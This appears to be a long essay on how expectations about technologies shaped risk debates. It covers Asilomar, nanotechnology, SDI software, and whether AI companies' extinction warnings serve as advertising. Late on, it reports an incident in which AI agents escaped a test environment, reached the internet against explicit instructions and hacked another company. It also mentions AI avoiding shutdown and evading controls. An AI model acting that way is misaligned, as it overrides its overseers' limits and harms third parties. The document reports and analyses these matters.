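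The conference focused on the risk that an engineered microbe would escape the laboratory and make people ill or upset an ecosystem, and it recommended containment. The statement sorted experiments into four levels of risk and matched each with precautions, from lab coats and a ban on eating to airlocks and compulsory showers. For the riskier work, scientists would also use weakened bacteria that could not survive outdoors. A few experiments, such as copying the genes for toxins, would have to wait. The fear of escape also led Berg and his co-authors to ask for research on whether laboratory bacteria survive in the wild and whether foreign DNA helps them do so, questions that molecular biologists did not usually study.

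The organisers of the Asilomar conference on recombinant DNA kept biological weapons off the agenda. In his opening remarks, David Baltimore called recombinant DNA "possibly the most potent technology for biological warfare", then said the meeting was not designed to deal with that (Cobb, 2025, *The Curious Incident of Crick in the Night-Time and Other Asilomar Enigmas*). One working group had asked for an international treaty against building modified microbes for military purposes. Baltimore explained that the organisers left this out of the draft statement because some participants saw it as a philosophical question about freedom of inquiry. The Soviet Union had secretly begun using recombinant DNA to develop weapons before the conference. Including the treaty request in the statement would probably not have stopped this, since the Soviet government went on to break the Biological Weapons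 Convention, which it had already signed.

Baltimore's remark counts against the idea that a shared belief in a technology's power decides which risks people study. He thought recombinant DNA was extremely powerful as a weapon, but still left weapons out of the discussion. A better explanation is that the organisers chose the risk that molecular biologists understood best and could reduce in their own laboratories.

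The conference also left out commerce. According to Yi, Stanford applied for a patent on the basic technique in November 1974, during the pause and three months before the conference, and Berg knew about it. In 1976 Herbert Boyer, one of the inventors, co-founded the company Genentech. Scientists at the University of California, San Francisco, later broke the new safety rules in the race to clone the insulin gene. Science for the People, a group of left-wing scientists, had sent the conference a document, but nobody from the group attended. Sydney Brenner, another of the organisers, recalled that most people "just read and threw away" the document.

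### Who was right about Asilomar?

The feared accident did not happen. Twenty years later, Berg and Singer (1995) reported in *The recombinant DNA controversy* that there had been "literally millions of experiments" and no documented hazard to public health. The promised benefits came more slowly than the scientists had expected, with new hormones, vaccines and diagnostic tests arriving from the mid-1980s. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the US medical research agency, had turned the conference's recommendations into guidelines in 1976 and relaxed them as evidence accumulated.

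At the conference's fiftieth anniversary, the historian Luis Campos set out three rival accounts of it, according to Rice Magazine's *A Scientific Reckoning Returns*. In one it is a model of responsible self-government, in another a needless disruption of science, and in the third an elitist meeting that shut other people out. Imperiale and Casadevall (2025), in *Two golden anniversaries in the biological sciences*, combine parts of the first two, calling the fears "greatly overstated" and the outcome a "remarkable success story". Both judgments can be correct, because when nobody can yet estimate a danger, it is sensible to start with strict rules and loosen them as evidence comes in.

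In *CRISPR Democracy* (*Issues in Science and Technology*, 2015), Sheila Jasanoff, Benjamin Hurlbut and Krishanu Saha argue that the scientists at Asilomar reduced a public question to the risks they knew best, and so expected everyone else to defer to them. Participants prepared for accidental escape but never considered what would happen if people deliberately planted modified organisms outdoors. Farmers, consumers and activists later fought over genetically modified crops for decades, with boycotts, lawsuits and wrecked field trials. According to the essay, they were reopening subjects that had been closed at Asilomar. In *Taking responsibility* (2025), Hurlbut argues that the meeting's legacy is this habit of scientific self-regulation rather than any particular rule.

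The essay also states that the organisers explicitly excluded ethics, but *Report of the Organizing Committee of the Asilomar Conference*, by Berg, Baltimore and colleagues, lists "ethical and legal concerns" arising from the research as one of five subject areas. Berg and Singer explain that the organisers deliberately left out the genetic engineering of plants, animals and people because time was short and such uses seemed too speculative. This is a reasonable defence for 1975, though it does not explain why NIH or anyone else waited so long to take the subject up. It is hard to know whether a wider agenda would have prevented the conflict over crops, which had other causes, such as distrust of large seed companies.

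A wider agenda has a drawback too, because its results can be harder to turn into policy. Making Science Public's *Asilomar 1975 and 2025* (2026) compares the original conference with an anniversary meeting where about 300 people discussed biological weapons, AI and many other topics. The scientists of 1975 had promised to restrain themselves, and NIH could turn that promise into rules. The 2025 meeting produced 27 "entreaties", each of which needed the support of only a tenth of the participants. These were requests for others to act, so regulators had no commitment to turn into policy.

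### From grey goo to toxic particles

Nanotechnology involves making materials and devices on the scale of nanometres, or billionths of a metre. In *Engines of Creation* (1986), the American engineer Eric Drexler imagined "assemblers", molecular machines that would build almost anything atom by atom, including copies of themselves. He expected them to bring abundance and repair human cells. He also warned that self-copying machines might escape control and consume the living world, a scenario that became known as "grey goo". In 2000 Bill Joy, the chief scientist of Sun Microsystems, repeated the warning in *Wired* magazine and proposed giving up the research. The chemist Richard Smalley, a Nobel laureate and a leading promoter of nanotechnology, replied that assemblers were physically impossible because their "fingers" would be too fat and too sticky to place single atoms.

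In 2003, while newspapers were covering this argument, the British government asked the Royal Society and the Royal Academy of Engineering to review the field. Their 2004 report, *Nanoscience and nanotechnologies*, found no evidence that self-replicating machines would arrive in the foreseeable future, and focused on particles that companies were already making. A chemical can behave differently as a nanoparticle, because more of its surface is exposed and the particles may reach parts of the body that larger ones do not. The academies recommended that regulators treat nanoparticles as new substances, even if the same chemical was already sold in a coarser form. They also wanted manufacturers to keep the particles out of the environment as far as possible until toxicologists knew more.

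Nobody has built Drexler's assembler, but toxicologists have found hazards in carbon nanotubes. In 2008 Craig Poland and colleagues put nanotubes into the abdominal cavities of mice. Long tubes caused inflammation and lesions like those from long asbestos fibres, whereas short or tangled tubes did not. In 2014 the World Health Organization's cancer agency classed one type of nanotube as possibly carcinogenic to humans.

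Fear of grey goo, though far-fetched, may have led to some ordinary toxicology research sooner. It was part of the public controversy that prompted the academies' inquiry, and the academies then directed researchers towards particles. This history does not quite support the view that an imaginary danger drew attention away from a real one. It helped that the academies examined Drexler's premise before deciding what to study.

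### Nordmann's "if and then"

Alfred Nordmann, a philosopher at the Technical University of Darmstadt, thought that many ethicists skipped that examination. In *If and Then* (2007), he describes a common two-step argument. It starts with an "if", a technology that might conceivably exist one day, and moves to a "then", a moral problem that demands attention now. By the end, the argument no longer treats the technology as hypothetical. For example, if people could conquer ageing, they would have to ask whether withholding the cure was a kind of murder. But it does not follow that anyone who doubts today's research on ageing is complicit in murder.

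Nordmann makes three objections to the argument. First, its proponents treat a bare possibility as a forecast, often by extending a trend line. Second, they waste ethical concern, which he calls "a scarce resource", on "incredible futures" while existing technologies go unexamined. Third, people cannot coherently imagine themselves as an entirely different kind of being, so they picture a machine with better specifications and debate that instead. He wants ethicists to ask why anyone should accept a given promise now. One subject he considers neglected is deep-brain stimulation, in which electrodes already change patients' movements and moods at the flick of a switch.

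He aims this criticism at both opponents and supporters of human enhancement, since their arguments over the future make it seem more certain. Nanowerk's *Ethical discussions concerning nanotechnology are often too futuristic* (2009) reports a later article in which Nordmann and Arie Rip complained that ethicists tend to go along with promoters' grand visions. Vinsel made the same complaint twelve years later, when he coined the word "criti-hype".

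Armin Grunwald, a German philosopher of technology, offers a partial reply. He accepts that speculation about future technology is not applied ethics, because there is no definite case to apply ethics to. But he gives it a place as "explorative philosophy" if its practitioners make clear what kind of knowledge they have about the future. A more direct reply is that people sensibly insure their houses against fires that will probably never happen. This answers the charge of waste only if someone can show that the chance of disaster is more than negligible and that preparing early helps.

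Nordmann's judgments of credibility have also had time to age. He mocked a workshop forecast about devices that let paralysed people spell words by concentrating. The devices had gone from 2 bits a minute in 2002 to 40 a few years later, and the workshop's minutes suggested that they might match natural speech by 2020. In 2023 two Californian teams reported implants that turned paralysed patients' attempts to speak into text at 62 and 78 words a minute, roughly half the speed of conversation. The forecast was too optimistic, but much closer than Nordmann expected. (He was right that such devices do not read thoughts. They decode the brain's commands to the muscles of speech.)

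Nordmann also criticised a passage by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who had written in 2006 that anyone picturing 2050 without human-level AI was making a big assumption. Nordmann replied that failing to rule something out is no reason to prepare for it. This is logically correct, but human-level AI is far less remote now than it was then. Nordmann does allow ethicists to examine a vision that "underwrites" research someone is currently paying for. AGI meets that test today, because companies raise money to build it.

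### The shield that nobody could test

In March 1983 President Ronald Reagan asked scientists to make nuclear weapons "impotent and obsolete". The Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI), which critics nicknamed Star Wars, would use sensors and weapons on the ground and in space to destroy Soviet missiles in flight. Computers would have to coordinate everything. David Parnas, a computer scientist with long experience of software for military aircraft, joined a panel advising the programme on the computing. He resigned in June 1985 and explained why in eight short essays, published together as *Software Aspects of Strategic Defense Systems* (Parnas, 1985).

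Parnas begins by contrasting software with most older kinds of engineering, such as bridge building, in which a small change in conditions produces a small change in behaviour. An engineer who tests a bridge under a few loads can therefore infer how it will behave under the loads in between. A large program has an enormous number of separate states, and a tiny change can send it into one that nobody has examined. Programmers cope by trial and error, releasing a program when they are finding new errors slowly enough and then repairing it in use. Parnas had seen debugging notes, for example, on the walls of trucks that carried computers in Vietnam.

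This method could not work for the missile shield. Its programmers would not know what the enemy's missiles and decoys looked like, or which of their own sensors would survive the first minutes. They could not rehearse a nuclear war, and a real one would end before they could fix the software. Mathematical proof would not help either, because the programs that Parnas had seen proved correct were under 500 lines long, and a proof only establishes that a program meets its specification. Nobody could write a specification for the shield that they trusted. Parnas concluded that even if the software happened to work, no one would have good reason to believe it would.

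Parnas also rejected AI as a way to make missile defense work. At the time, "expert systems" copied rules of thumb from human experts, and programmers added a new rule whenever the old ones failed. Parnas distrusted these systems because nobody could predict when they would break down. They also needed human experts to copy, and nobody was an expert at telling warheads from decoys in flight.

Computer Professionals for Social Responsibility, which grew out of discussions among computer scientists in Palo Alto about the danger of nuclear war, took up the case. Lucy Suchman, the anthropologist who objects to treating AI as a single thing, was a founding member. In October 1985, the group helped to organise a debate at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology on whether SDI's computing requirements could be met. Bowyer (2002) later turned the debate into a teaching case for engineering students.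 The rest of Parnas's panel disagreed with him and reported that the software was feasible if designers divided the shield into loosely connected parts, so that one failure would not bring down the others. This design would limit the damage from an error, but it would not make a realistic test possible.

Parnas deliberately left politics aside. Soviet leaders, however, took the possibility of a working shield seriously because it might let the United States strike first and survive the retaliation. At the Reykjavik summit in 1986, Mikhail Gorbachev offered deep cuts in nuclear weapons if Reagan would keep SDI in the laboratory for ten years. Reagan refused, and they left without an agreement. The expectation of a shield that had not been built had affected negotiations over thousands of nuclear weapons. Parnas's essays could not address that danger, because it came from what governments believed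 about the shield, whether or not the software worked.

His arguments did not stop the funding. Some people told Parnas that they knew the software was impossible but wanted the programme to continue because it might pay for good research. They resemble the British AI researchers who admitted to Galanos that they exaggerated to win funding. Parnas replied that the Pentagon was bad at choosing research and that everyone on his panel stood to profit from a favourable answer. Panel members received $1,000 a day, according to *Scientist Quits Antimissile Panel, Saying Task Is Impossible* (Mohr, 1985). The promise-requirement cycle continued with smaller promises until 1993, when the Clinton administration ended SDI after the government had spent about $30 billion. The United States now has interceptors meant to stop a handful of missiles from a country such as North Korea, and in January 2025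 President Donald Trump ordered a new attempt at a national shield.

The fact that no shield was built supports Parnas less than it seems to, because engineers never installed the full software and watched it fail. The space weapons were not ready either, and the Soviet Union had collapsed. But Parnas argued that a system nobody can test under realistic conditions does not deserve trust, and that argument has held up.

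### How far the comparison with AI goes

Correctly predicting how powerful a technology will be is little help in predicting its dangers. Molecular biologists were right that recombinant DNA would transform their field, but they prepared for an accident that did not happen and declined to discuss a weapons programme that was already under way. Someone who expects AI to transform society could likewise be right and still study the wrong risk.

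Three famous cases cannot show how often this happens, and there are counterexamples. In 1939, a nuclear chain reaction powerful enough for a bomb was still hypothetical. A critic like Nordmann might have told the physicists who treated it as urgent to focus on something more credible, but they were proved right within six years.

AI safety researchers have treated the 1975 Asilomar conference on recombinant DNA as a precedent. One of them, Katja Grace, wrote a case study of it for an institute concerned with AI risk, and in 2017 AI researchers met in the same place to agree on a list of principles. But the conditions of 1975 were unusual. Few laboratories could do the work, most depended on public grants, and there were no products to withdraw. Michael Imperiale, a microbiologist quoted by Connecticut Public (2025), recalls "a very tiny number of people" who could be kept more or less under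 control. The most capable AI models come from private companies with paying customers, and funding agencies have much less power over those companies.

Containment also suits some AI research better than the rest. A laboratory that tests a model before release, to see whether it helps with weapons or evades its controls, is doing roughly what Asilomar recommended. But companies build AI to release it. A chatbot in millions of homes is more like a genetically modified crop, which people released on purpose and which the 1975 precautions did not cover.

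Parnas's conclusions about AI do not apply to current systems, because he was judging programs built from hand-written rules. He also doubted that automatic programming would bring more than modest gains, and the spread of AI coding tools through the software industry is evidence against this view. The shield's impossible standard does not apply to most uses of AI either. Reagan wanted protection against nearly every warhead at the first attempt, whereas a translation program can be useful despite its mistakes, and its makers can correct them afterwards.

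That reasoning fails if a mistake could not be corrected. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that engineers would have only one chance to control a machine capable of overpowering humanity, and could not fully test their methods on weaker machines first. Unlike Parnas, they accept that the technology could be as capable as promised, but they distrust the engineers' assurances for much the same reason he did.

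## Do warnings of catastrophe help the companies that issue them?

Since 2023, critics have asked whether warnings of an AI catastrophe are a kind of advertising. Many of the people who give these warnings run or work for AI companies, and they gain if investors come to believe that AI is powerful. David Parnas, by contrast, gave up a paid seat on a Pentagon panel to warn that nobody could trust the missile shield.

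The charge often combines three claims: that the people who issue the warnings don't believe them, that the warnings promote the product even when the speaker is sincere, and that people founded the companies partly out of fear of advanced AI. Any one of these can be true while the others are false. For example, a founder might start a company out of real fear and then find that talking about it puts customers off.

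The British writer Richard Seymour made two of these claims within about a week in September 2026. On X, he called AI risk "100 percent bullshit" and "a PR game", as Leigh Phillips recounts in Jacobin's *AI Hype Is Real. So Is AI Risk* (2026). In an article, Jacobin's *AI Doomsaying Is an Aggressive Sales Pitch* (2026), Seymour wrote that he did not doubt the good faith of the researchers who issue the warnings, but argued that talk of extinction still presents their work as supremely important and worth enormous investment.

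### Fear and the founding of three laboratories

Fear of intelligent machines is much older than the companies. Alan Turing wrote in 1951 that people should expect machines to take control at some stage. Yudkowsky was publishing warnings about superintelligence long before anyone could sell a chatbot. According to Arc, he influenced many people in Silicon Valley but found no larger audience. Altman wrote on Twitter in February 2023 that Yudkowsky had helped DeepMind get funding and was "critical in the decision to start openai". (He was partly teasing, since Yudkowsky wanted nobody to build such machines.)

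Demis Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman founded DeepMind in London in 2010. Legg had discussed the dangers of superintelligent machines at the end of his doctoral thesis, and in a 2011 interview on the forum LessWrong he called AI his "number 1 risk for this century". Two early investors had links to Yudkowsky. Peter Thiel helped fund Yudkowsky's research institute, and Jaan Tallinn, who helped build Skype, had become alarmed after reading Yudkowsky's essays and wanted to keep watch on DeepMind's work. When Google bought DeepMind in 2014, the founders made an ethics board a condition of the sale. Some of the founders and their backers clearly feared AI, but it is harder to show that this fear raised the money. DeepMind mainly promised investors that it would build general intelligence.

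The record on OpenAI is fuller because Elon Musk later sued the company, and the case made many of the founders' emails public. In a February 2015 blog post, Altman described superhuman machine intelligence as "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity". That May he wrote to Musk that stopping people from developing AI was almost certainly impossible, so it would be good for "someone other than Google to do it first". The argument has three premises: someone will build superhuman AI, it will be dangerous, and a careful builder will make it less so. The founders launched OpenAI in December 2015 as a non-profit and promised to work for humanity as a whole.

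Altman's email is weaker evidence of sincerity than it looks, because he was recruiting Musk, who was rich and already afraid of Google's AI. Stronger evidence comes from September 2017, when two other founders, Ilya Sutskever and Greg Brockman, told Musk that the company structure he wanted could give him absolute control over AGI. OpenAI depended on his money at the time, and he left its board a few months later. If the founders had invented the danger for publicity, they would have had little reason to argue about it in private with a major donor.

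Earlier in 2017, Open Philanthropy (now called Coefficient Giving), a grant-maker financed mainly by the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna, had promised OpenAI $30 million over three years. Open Philanthropy's director, Holden Karnofsky, joined OpenAI's board. In explaining the grant publicly, Open Philanthropy wrote that it expected the benefit to come less from the money than from the partnership, which would give it a say in how OpenAI handled safety. It also disclosed that two OpenAI employees, Dario Amodei and Paul Christiano, were technical advisers to Open Philanthropy and shared a house with Karnofsky, who was engaged to Amodei's sister Daniela.

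The grant made up a little under a quarter of the roughly $130 million that the non-profit received in donations. It is the clearest case of a company that builds AI receiving money because of fears of catastrophe. Microsoft later committed far more in return for access to a product, investing $1 billion in 2019 and announcing a further $10 billion in January 2023.

Dario and Daniela Amodei left OpenAI with several colleagues and founded Anthropic in 2021. Tallinn led the first investment round, of $124 million, and Moskovitz took part. Sam Bankman-Fried, a cryptocurrency entrepreneur whom a jury later convicted of fraud, led the second, of $580 million. All three men had supported effective altruism or causes close to it. The movement tries to work out how to do the most good, and many of its members rank AI among the gravest dangers. In 2023 Anthropic said its founders expected AI to matter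 as much as the industrial revolution but were not "confident it will go well". When it announced the first round, however, it had described current systems as unreliable and opaque and did not mention extinction.

So fear was part of the reason OpenAI and Anthropic were founded, and probably DeepMind too. Each new laboratory was also partly a response to an earlier one, so people who feared a race kept adding competitors to it. According to Seymour's article in Jacobin, the function of the warnings is to justify the company, on the grounds that less scrupulous people would otherwise get there first. Cal Newport, a computer scientist, mocks the same reasoning in *Dear AI Companies*. He imagines Ford announcing that its pickup trucks may soon burst into flames, and that it can do nothing about this while "less cautious" carmakers exist.

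Newport's comparison leaves out the founders' premise that others would build the machine anyway. If that was true in 2015, a careful laboratory might reduce the danger, but if OpenAI's success persuaded others to try, the company increased it. Nobody can test what would have happened without OpenAI, but the founders had an obvious interest in believing their premise, because it justified building the machine themselves.

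### The letters of 2023

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that had received money from Musk, published an open letter asking all laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. Musk, Bengio and the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak signed, but the heads of OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic did not. Two months later those three heads signed the one-sentence statement on extinction, which did not ask them to do anything specific.

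The companies with the most to lose from a pause did not back the letter calling for one, though critics often discuss both letters as if the industry had written them. Most signatories had no rival laboratory to protect. Musk had the clearest motive for insincerity, because he had registered a new AI company, xAI, earlier in the month the letter appeared, and a pause would have given it time to catch up. But he had also been warning about AI in public since 2014, so he may have been both worried and opportunistic.

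The charge that such warnings are advertising appeared within days. Brian Merchant, then a columnist at the *Los Angeles Times*, argued that OpenAI did not need to worry about frightening customers because it was selling "fearsome power". Techdirt's *The AI Doomers’ Playbook* cites his column alongside an argument by the journalist Joseph Bernstein, who, like Vinsel, thought alarm about Facebook's influence supported the company's pitch to advertisers.

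In Undark, Ryan Calo, a law professor at the University of Washington, made a more careful argument about the extinction statement. He knew many of the signatories and thought most of them were genuinely afraid, but he saw two advantages for the industry. Talking about a distant threat costs a company less than repairing biased or error-prone products, and a technology that might end human existence sounds important enough to buy. Calo added that even business customers who doubt the technology may fear being left behind by competitors.

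Calo expected that efforts to reduce the risk of extinction would amount to white papers, workshops and donations to friendly laboratories. That was a reasonable guess in 2023, but by September 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar were planning a bill to ban superintelligent AI permanently. One reader had pointed out beneath Calo's article that a halt to development would also prevent some of the other harms on his list. A halt would do nothing about systems already in use, but it would be expensive for the companies.

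### What warnings might do for a company

Three academic studies try to explain how talk of catastrophe could promote a technology. They propose different mechanisms, involving attention, time and authority.

In *Ask Me Anything! How ChatGPT Got Hyped Into Being*, Jascha Bareis, a researcher in Karlsruhe, argues that warnings of doom and promises of salvation both held the audience's attention, and that attention attracts the venture capital young companies need. He read the websites of leading chatbots, the public remarks of 19 well-known men in or around the technology industry, and a selection of *New York Times* articles from November 2022 to August 2024. In his account, companies first presented chatbots as sources of knowledge. Journalists then reported on the chatbots' eerie behaviour, newspapers described a battle between technology giants, and the excitement peaked with the two letters.

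Bareis found that the language of battle came more from the *New York Times* than from chief executives. Sundar Pichai of Google told the newspaper that the word "race" sometimes worried him.

Borrowing from the philosopher Harry Frankfurt, Bareis also suggests that people who spread hype are usually neither truthful nor lying, because they do not care whether what they say is true. This is possible, but he could not establish it by reading what they said. His list of prominent figures also groups Altman and Mark Zuckerberg with Bengio, a university professor, and Hinton, who left Google in 2023 to speak freely about the danger. Bareis recommends denying such people a stage, even for the purpose of criticising them. That advice would be dangerous if some of them were right, and he offers no way to find out whether they are.

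*Deep Hype in Artificial General Intelligence* (Belsunces Gonçalves, 2025) distinguishes "deep hype" from ordinary hype mainly by its timescale. Ordinary hype concerns a product that people will soon be able to try, so disappointment follows within a few years. Deep hype is a promise to transform civilisation at some undefined date, and it rests on so many uncertainties that nobody can check it now. Belsunces Gonçalves lists nine of these uncertainties, drawn from the statements of AGI's promoters. Four concern the technology: what AGI means, what people would use it for, when it will arrive and how it would make money. The other five concern its consequences for government, the economy, relations between states, human survival and ethics.

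In this account, fears of extinction are "wishful worries", the historian David Brock's term for problems that would be nice to have compared with the real ones. These fears make the technology seem inevitable and its makers seem like humanity's guardians. Belsunces Gonçalves cites Worldcoin, another of Altman's ventures, as one example. It offers a system of identity and finance for a world changed by AI, so Altman would be selling both the technology that causes the problem and a remedy for it.

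The concept explains how a promise can survive for decades without a result. It fits some promoters better than others. Legg said in 2011 that there was an even chance of AGI by 2028, and Amodei wrote in October 2024 that powerful AI could arrive as early as 2026. Anyone can check a dated forecast, and it becomes deep hype only if the forecaster keeps moving the date and suffers no loss of credit. Belsunces Gonçalves does not follow individual forecasters to see whether this happens. The paper is a work of theory with illustrative quotations, and it treats the infeasibility of AGI as close to settled, so a reader who disagrees about the technology has little reason to accept the rest. (It also places the pause letter after Altman's Senate testimony of May 2023, although the letter came first.)

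Barkett is concerned with authority. *The Compulsory Imaginary* compares Altman's *The Intelligence Age*, an essay of about a thousand words from September 2024, with Amodei's *Machines of Loving Grace*, which appeared the following month and is about ten times as long. Barkett finds four moves in both:

- The writer distances himself from people who make prophecies about AI, then makes some.
- He presents AGI as the next step in human history, so that the decisions of particular companies and investors drop out of sight.
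- He admits that there are risks, but the admission does not make the promise any smaller.
- He describes a future that only companies like his could deliver, without discussing their commercial interests.

Amodei begins by explaining that he had mostly avoided writing about AI's benefits, partly because companies that do so can sound like propagandists. He then predicts, among other things, that AI will prevent most infectious disease and double the human lifespan. Altman gives risk a couple of sentences before returning to the "tremendous" upside. Barkett argues that anyone in their position would feel pressure to write this way, and does not accuse either man of bad faith.

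Barkett thinks a mention of danger makes a hopeful essay sound balanced, whereas Merchant thought the danger itself was the attraction. The two essays Barkett discusses are optimistic, so they cannot show what a warning alone does. Barkett acknowledges that the two men who wrote them might simply have imitated each other, and that there is no comparable company to test the theory on. Amodei's preface counts slightly against the advertising charge, since he thought talk of benefits would sound like propaganda.

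### Jacob Coxon's resignation

On 8 September 2026, Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had worked at OpenAI for more than two years and then at Anthropic, announced on X that he was resigning. He wrote that both companies were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives" (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026). He added that the people building AI earnestly believed it could kill everyone by the end of the decade, and that this was "not a marketing stunt". Evan Hubinger, a senior safety researcher who remained at Anthropic, confirmed that he and others there worried about this. He put the chance of human extinction from AI within ten years at more than 10 per cent.

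Fortune (2026) counted at least four occasions since 2023 when more senior people had made much the same argument. This time, the post passed 100 million views on X's counter.

Coxon had left two months before his Anthropic shares would have become his to keep. "I no longer have anything to gain by juicing up Anthropic's valuation," he told Axios' *Scoop* (2026). That is good evidence that he was sincere, especially because the shares promised to be very valuable. It is weaker evidence that colleagues who stayed are sincere. Gary Marcus reported in August, in *Anthropic's $30 trillion fantasy*, that Anthropic had sometimes asked job candidates whether they could accept its stock falling to zero. A company that thought it might have to stop for safety's sake would ask this, but so might any young company that wanted to avoid disappointing its employees.

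People on the right as well as the left claimed that the whole thing was staged. A writer for The Daily Wire called it "an op" to win more government control over the economy, but added that people should take the concerns seriously anyway. Marcus defended Coxon, although he thinks extinction by 2030 is an absurd prediction. In *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans*, he objected to false accounts of Coxon's career and to an unsupported claim that Coxon was a Democratic operative. Marcus valued the post as testimony about what people inside the two companies think, which Coxon was in a position to know. He judged the forecast separately, and thought that constant attention to such forecasts had made AI's existing harms worse.

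Most critics set aside whether the warnings were sincere and asked who benefited from them. The Canadian technology critic Paris Marx argued in *Big AI Wants You to Believe It Could Destroy the World* that stories of rogue AI agents generate press coverage and impress potential investors, while the companies themselves do more damage, above all to the environment. Michael Serazio, a professor of communication at Boston College, accepted that the danger might be real but argued in *AI might “kill us all.” That’s still a savvy sales pitch* that a warning can be "both alarmist and advertising". Very expensive companies need to be selling a very powerful technology, and a customer may reason that AI capable of wiping out civilisation can also handle simple tasks such as answering emails.

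Seymour also argued that a language model has no more goals of its own than a thermostat does. In his view, researchers speak of its "goals" as a convenient way to predict its output, then slip into treating them as real causes that could produce further goals, such as avoiding being switched off. If he is right, the warnings overstate what the technology can do, which is the part of a criti-hype charge that critics often leave out. But a machine can be dangerous without an inner life. A thermostat with a faulty sensor can overheat a house, and a program that reliably gets round the obstacles to a task could do great damage even if "goal" were only a figure of speech.

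In Jacobin, Phillips replied to the left-wing critics by citing a recent incident in which OpenAI agents broke out of a test environment, reached the open internet against explicit instructions, and hacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. Phillips agreed that the industry had a long record of hype, from cryptocurrency to the metaverse, but he pointed out that in the fable of the boy who cried wolf, the wolf eventually comes. The incident fell far short of extinction and cannot support Hubinger's figure of 10 per cent. But because the victim was another company, it is evidence against treating every story of a rogue agent as publicity.

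### What warnings cost

The economist Noah Smith argued in *AI has the worst sales pitch I've ever seen*, published in March 2026, that fear is an odd way to sell AI. He imagined a company selling a microwave oven that cooks food perfectly but also paralyses the buyer's family, and might do worse, and said nobody would want it.

The comparison is imperfect, however, because Smith's microwave and Newport's burning truck would injure the people who buy them, while an uncontrolled superintelligence would harm everyone, including people who had never used a chatbot. A firm that cancels its subscription does not make itself safer, and it may lose ground to competitors that keep theirs. A warning of extinction therefore gives customers much less reason to stay away than a warning about an ordinary dangerous product would, though it should still frighten voters.

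The warnings have harmed the companies among voters and politicians. Willison (2026) quotes an AI leader who agrees that the public has a negative view of AI but denies that warnings are the main cause. The leader blames a decades-old distrust of companies and governments, and rejects the "glitzy marketing campaign" that some people had urged Anthropic to run, evidently because they thought the warnings were bad for business. Other critics took the companies at their word. *If You Think Your Product Could Wipe Out Humanity, It Shouldn’t Exist*, an article in Current Affairs, has a title that is the obvious reply to a chief executive who signs an extinction statement.

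One lawsuit concerned the warnings themselves. On 18 September 2026, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI (formerly xAI). They alleged that the companies' leaders had made an illegal agreement among competitors when they publicly supported slowing AI development, according to the Associated Press's *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown* (2026). Amodei had asked the US government for a narrow antitrust exemption so that companies could discuss safety, while Altman had said that safety work did not need to wait for one. The lawsuit may fail, but it gives executives a reason to say less about slowing down, whatever they believe.

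The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) created a larger problem for the companies. In October it confirmed that it had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI over possible violations of consumer protection law, CBS News reported in *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (2026). It reportedly wanted documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies. Later that month it demanded testimony from Anthropic executives. Anthropic said the investigation could bring significant costs and force it to change the design of its models, according to Axios's *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe* (2026).

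At least some of this trouble came from incidents, and perhaps from the companies' openness about them, rather than from predictions of extinction. The FTC began its investigation in the summer, before Coxon resigned, and the documents it sought mostly concern things the companies' systems had already done. A company takes a much greater risk by admitting that its agent broke into someone's computer than by making a general remark about the fate of humanity. This fits quite well with Calo's suspicion that distant threats are less risky to discuss than present ones.

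### Does fear raise money?

A researcher testing whether warnings promote the product would need to know what investors and customers do after hearing one. None of the three academic studies measured this. Bareis lists the lack of investment data as a limitation, and Belsunces Gonçalves cites the size of investments without separating the effect of fear from the effect of hope. A better study could compare how companies describe their products in public with what they tell investors in private. An experimenter could also show professional investors descriptions of the same company with and without a warning of catastrophe, and ask what they would pay for the company.

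The evidence is mostly indirect. Serazio studied more than seventy AI commercials and found that they sell efficiency and a feeling of empowerment, through scenes such as organising a book club or writing a child's fan letter. The companies evidently do not think warnings of extinction appeal to ordinary customers. If the warnings work as advertising, they must work mainly on investors, governments or large firms.

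In April 2023 the news site TechCrunch reported on fundraising documents in which Anthropic predicted that its models could begin to automate large parts of the economy. Anthropic also suggested that the companies with the best models in 2025 and 2026 might be too far ahead for anyone to catch. Like the warnings, this pitch to investors depends on the strong form of the capability premise, but it raises money by promising profit and a lasting lead. OpenAI was similarly direct on the day that Coxon resigned. According to Fortune (2026), it told reporters at a briefing on a mathematical breakthrough that it had begun training a much more powerful model.

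Critics also make this charge about individual models. *Capitalist Unrealism* (Katch, 2026) discusses the accusation that the campaign around Anthropic's Mythos model was the height of "doom marketing", in which companies attract investors and journalists with harrowing claims about their own products. Claims about a particular model can at least be tested, because outside experts can find out whether it has the dangerous abilities its maker describes. If it does, the warning may still attract buyers, but it also gives the public accurate information that they need.

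Anthropic sold shares to the public on 19 November 2026, ten weeks after Coxon's widely read post warning of extinction and naming the company. It was the largest initial public offering on record, and the price rose 17 per cent on the first day (Associated Press, *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever*, 2026). The warning had not kept investors away. They may have taken it as proof of the company's power, or ignored it and looked at the revenue, but the share price doesn't show which.

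A warning could also help a company by giving it a reputation for caution, a benefit the "fearsome power" theory misses. Anthropic presents itself as the careful laboratory, and a bank or hospital that is nervous about AI may prefer a supplier that talks about danger. Researchers who share the fear may also prefer to work there. The company would lose this benefit if customers or employees decided that the caution was only talk, and Coxon's resignation threatened its reputation in this way.

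## How do expectations steer research money?

Investors buy shares in an AI company hoping for a profit. Most donors and governments that pay for safety research outside the companies expect no profit, so their choices depend more directly on what they believe AI will be able to do. Tracing such a belief to a funded project means finding out how it reached funders and what they then paid for.

### Forums, forecasts, papers and prizes

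As a graduate student at Berkeley, Shazeda Ahmed often met effective altruists at AI events, where they were peripheral to the discussion. In 2022, the FTX Future Fund, Bankman-Fried's grant-making body, began giving large sums to people who shared their concerns. Ahmed wanted to see what a small, close-knit group would do with so much money. This led to *Field-Building and the Epistemic Culture of AI Safety*, which Ahmed and four colleagues from Princeton University published in the journal First Monday in 2024.

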